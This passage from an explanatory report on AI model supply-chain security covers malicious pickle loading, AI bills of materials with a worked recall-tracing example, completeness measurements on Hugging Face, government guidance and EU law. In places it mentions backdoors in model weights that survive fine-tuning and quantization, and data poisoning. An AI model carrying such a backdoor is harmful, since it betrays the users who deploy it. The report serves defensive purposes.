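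Nguyen and colleagues also examined 1,156 Python files to see how programs load the flagged models. They found 553 places where the code loaded a model in a way that matched its reported weakness. Of these, 272 used a loading function that the researchers classed as having no safeguard against malicious pickle files. In another 261, the developer had left a safeguard out or turned it off. Some of the 261 may be safe, because recent versions of PyTorch restrict pickle loading by default.

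Developers who use ordinary software packages have tools such as npm audit and GitHub's Dependabot, which compare a project's packages with lists of known vulnerabilities and alert the developer to any match. Nguyen and colleagues found no equivalent for models. They suggest putting a warning in Hugging Face's download function, which many other libraries call. The warning would reach developers who never visit a model's page, but only when they next request the model from the hub, so it would not reach a server that already has a copy.

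### An ingredient list for a model

A bill of materials is a list of the parts in a product. Software companies use a software bill of materials, or SBOM, to find which of their programs contain a faulty library. An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, also lists models and datasets.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of the minimum information such a record should contain. Cybersecurity agencies from the seven countries wrote it with the European Commission. Its elements fall into seven groups covering the record itself, the whole AI system, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure, security measures and performance. They supplement the elements for ordinary software, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners updated in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

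Suppose an imaginary company, Molar, fine-tunes a model called xray-reader to sort dental X-rays by urgency. A much shortened entry for the new model might look like this (a real hash has 64 characters):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model name | molar/xray-triage |
| Version | 2.1 |
| Hash of the weights | 7be2…90c4 |
| Base model | dental-lab/xray-reader, hash 5d02…77bf |
| Datasets | clinic-scans-2025 |
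| Licence | Apache 2.0 |
| Signature | Molar's, covering all the fields above |

A volunteer quantizes Molar's model, and a software firm puts the quantized version into an app for dentists. Each of them writes a record too:

| Product | Its own hash | Hash of the model it came from or contains |
|---|---|---|
| xray-triage | 7be2…90c4 | 5d02…77bf |
| xray-triage-4bit | e310…5a6d | 7be2…90c4 |
| Dentist's app | c48f…12b9 | e310…5a6d |

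Researchers then discover that xray-reader is malicious, and its hub publishes the hash 5d02…77bf. A hospital that has collected these records can trace the problem in three steps:

1. It searches the last column for 5d02…77bf and finds xray-triage.
2. It searches for that model's hash, 7be2…90c4, and finds the quantized version.
3. It searches for e310…5a6d and finds the app, which is the only one of these products on its computers.

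Searching the hospital's disks for the original hash would have found nothing, because fine-tuning and quantization both change the file.

Users can't trace a model's full lineage through bills of materials if any publisher in the chain leaves out its base model. If each of three publishers independently records it 80% of the time, the chance of tracing the whole chain is 0.8³, or about 51%, and the chance is lower for longer chains.

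The records show what to investigate, but not whether the app is dangerous. Malicious code in the original pickle file would probably not have reached the app, but a backdoor in the weights might have survived both conversions. The G7 group therefore includes a link to information about known vulnerabilities. It also warns that a bill of materials is not enough by itself and needs to be used with scanners and security advisories.

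The same method works when the fault is in the data. *AIBoMGen* (2026) cites a Stanford University investigation that found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public collection of images for training models. Finding the models that used LAION-5B requires a record of each model's datasets.

### How complete the records are

The two main formats for bills of materials are CycloneDX and SPDX. Both began as formats for ordinary software and now have fields for AI. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security tools and advice, offers a free program that reads a model's page on Hugging Face and produces a CycloneDX record. The program also scores how complete the record is.

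Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, ran this program on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The average score was 54.3 out of 100, and no model scored above 68.7.

| Part of the record | Points available | Average share of fields present |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata, such as purpose and supplier | 20 | 40% |
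| Basic facts, such as name and licence | 20 | 81.8% |
| Model card, such as datasets and limitations | 30 | 19.5% |
| Links to code, papers and downloads | 10 | 68.0% |

Multiplying each share by the points available and adding the results gives about 57. The average is lower because the program also deducts 5% or more when important fields are missing.

Even 54.3 overstates how much publishers document. The required fields include the format's name and the record's serial number, so every record gets those 20 points even if the publisher has documented nothing.

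Licences appeared in 73% of the records and datasets in 39%. Only 17% listed technical limitations, and 0.2% had a meaningful description. None of the 97,940 records had an entry for intended use. The program probably caused some of these gaps, since many model cards discuss intended use and it may not recognise the text. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the program extracts information may affect which fields appear.

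The results are also of limited use for judging whether a recall would work. They do not show how often the records named a base model, gave a hash of the weights or carried a signature. Many of the 269 records with the top score were for GGUF copies of well-known models. A good score for such a copy does not show that anyone could trace it to the exact file it came from.

### When publishers leave things out or lie

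One objection to AIBOMs is that they depend on publishers to be honest and thorough. *AIBoMGen* points out that nobody can guarantee the accuracy of model cards, because their creators write them by hand. A program that turns a model card into a structured record copies the card's mistakes. An attacker can also falsely claim to have used a respectable base model and dataset.

*AIBoMGen* proposes generating the record automatically during training. According to Erfan and colleagues, the system records the datasets, software environment and hashes, then signs the result. This prevents forgotten fields and makes later changes detectable. It helps only with models trained on such a system, so an attacker can avoid it by training elsewhere.

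False records matter less for a recall than this objection suggests. In the example, the hospital needs honest records from Molar, the volunteer and the software firm, not from the attacker who published xray-reader. They have no obvious reason to hide where their model came from, and each can compute the hash of the file they downloaded without relying on its publisher. Missing records are probably a bigger problem for a recall than false ones.

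Publishers may still see little reason to produce AIBOMs, since most of the benefit goes to other people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), a memo from an American think tank, urges policymakers to encourage both the supply of AIBOMs and the demand for them. In March 2026, several governments' security agencies also encouraged demand from buyers.

### The March 2026 guidance

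The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, first published guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025. Seven agencies joined it for an expanded version in March 2026: the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore and the United Kingdom, South Korea's National Intelligence Service and the US National Security Agency. According to the list of changes in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the main additions cover risk management, quarantining outside data and testing models' performance.

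The full text, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, is for organisations that develop or use AI. It assigns most of the tasks to buyers, recommending that they identify their suppliers and subcontractors, examine each supplier's security, require an AIBOM and an SBOM or equivalent documents, and plan for incidents in their AI supply chain.

Suppliers should report vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them. The agencies tell buyers to put security requirements in contracts, which could include a right to audit the supplier or a ban on training models with the buyer's data. But someone who downloads a free model from a stranger usually has no such contract and little power to demand one.

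The agencies recommend model file formats that hold only weights or cannot run code, along with safe loading settings, and write that these rarely have significant downsides. That is fair for most new models, though PyTorch's restricted loader cannot open some popular pickle files. The agencies also recommend "immutable graph formats", which fix a model's structure. These would not help if an attacker changed the structure before publishing the file, as Li and colleagues did with models from phone apps.

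The agencies call choosing trusted sources simple and effective, but add, "Treat all content sourced from the web as untrusted." They advise buyers to look for models with information about training data, known limitations and safety tests. The fake Privacy Filter had a copied model card, which shows that good documentation doesn't establish who published a model.

The guidance recommends hashes, checksums and digital signatures for verification, but warns that these do not reveal changes made before publication. It also advises organisations to keep a registry of the exact model versions they have checked, tested and approved, and to repeat the checks for each new version. This is some of the most useful advice in the document, because a registry lets a company find out quickly whether it uses a recalled model and gives developers an approved version to pin.

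Two of the agencies' other suggestions are weaker. The first is "reproducible builds", in which a publisher releases a model's components and instructions so that users can make the model themselves and compare hashes. This is rarely practical for large models. The second is to prune, compress or fine-tune a model to disrupt hidden malware and some kinds of poisoning. This may destroy a program hidden in the weights, but backdoors have survived further training, and quantization, a common form of compression, activates the attack that Egashira and colleagues built. A company that modifies a model this way needs to test it again.

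### What the law requires

The March guidance creates no legal duties and, according to its disclaimer, should not be treated as legal advice. The G7 list is also voluntary, although the working group notes that some countries' laws may already require certain elements.

The European Union has two laws that can apply to distributed models. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers software and connected devices sold or otherwise supplied commercially in the EU. As adopted, it requires manufacturers to report, from 11 September 2026, actively exploited vulnerabilities, and its main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to keep an SBOM covering at least their product's direct dependencies and take care that outside components, including free and open-source ones, do not make the product insecure.

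A firm that sells an app containing a downloaded model will therefore be responsible for the app's security, even if the model was free. The Act does not specifically require an AIBOM. It defines software as computer code, which leaves some doubt about whether a file of weights counts as software by itself.

Volunteers who publish free software without making money from it are generally outside the Act. Organisations that support open-source software for commercial use, such as foundations, have lighter duties than manufacturers. Hosting other people's software on an open repository does not by itself make a hub responsible for placing that software on the market.

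The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, since 2 August 2025. Providers must document the model for regulators and give companies that build on it the information they need. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

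A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights, structure and usage information public, does not have to supply the documentation for regulators or other companies. It still needs the copyright policy and the summary. The exemption does not cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Providers of those models must also protect them against cyberattacks.

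Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model's provider is the developer who uploads it to a hub, not the hub itself. Someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most volunteers who quantize or lightly fine-tune a model use far less than that, so the AI Act does not require them to record which model they started from.
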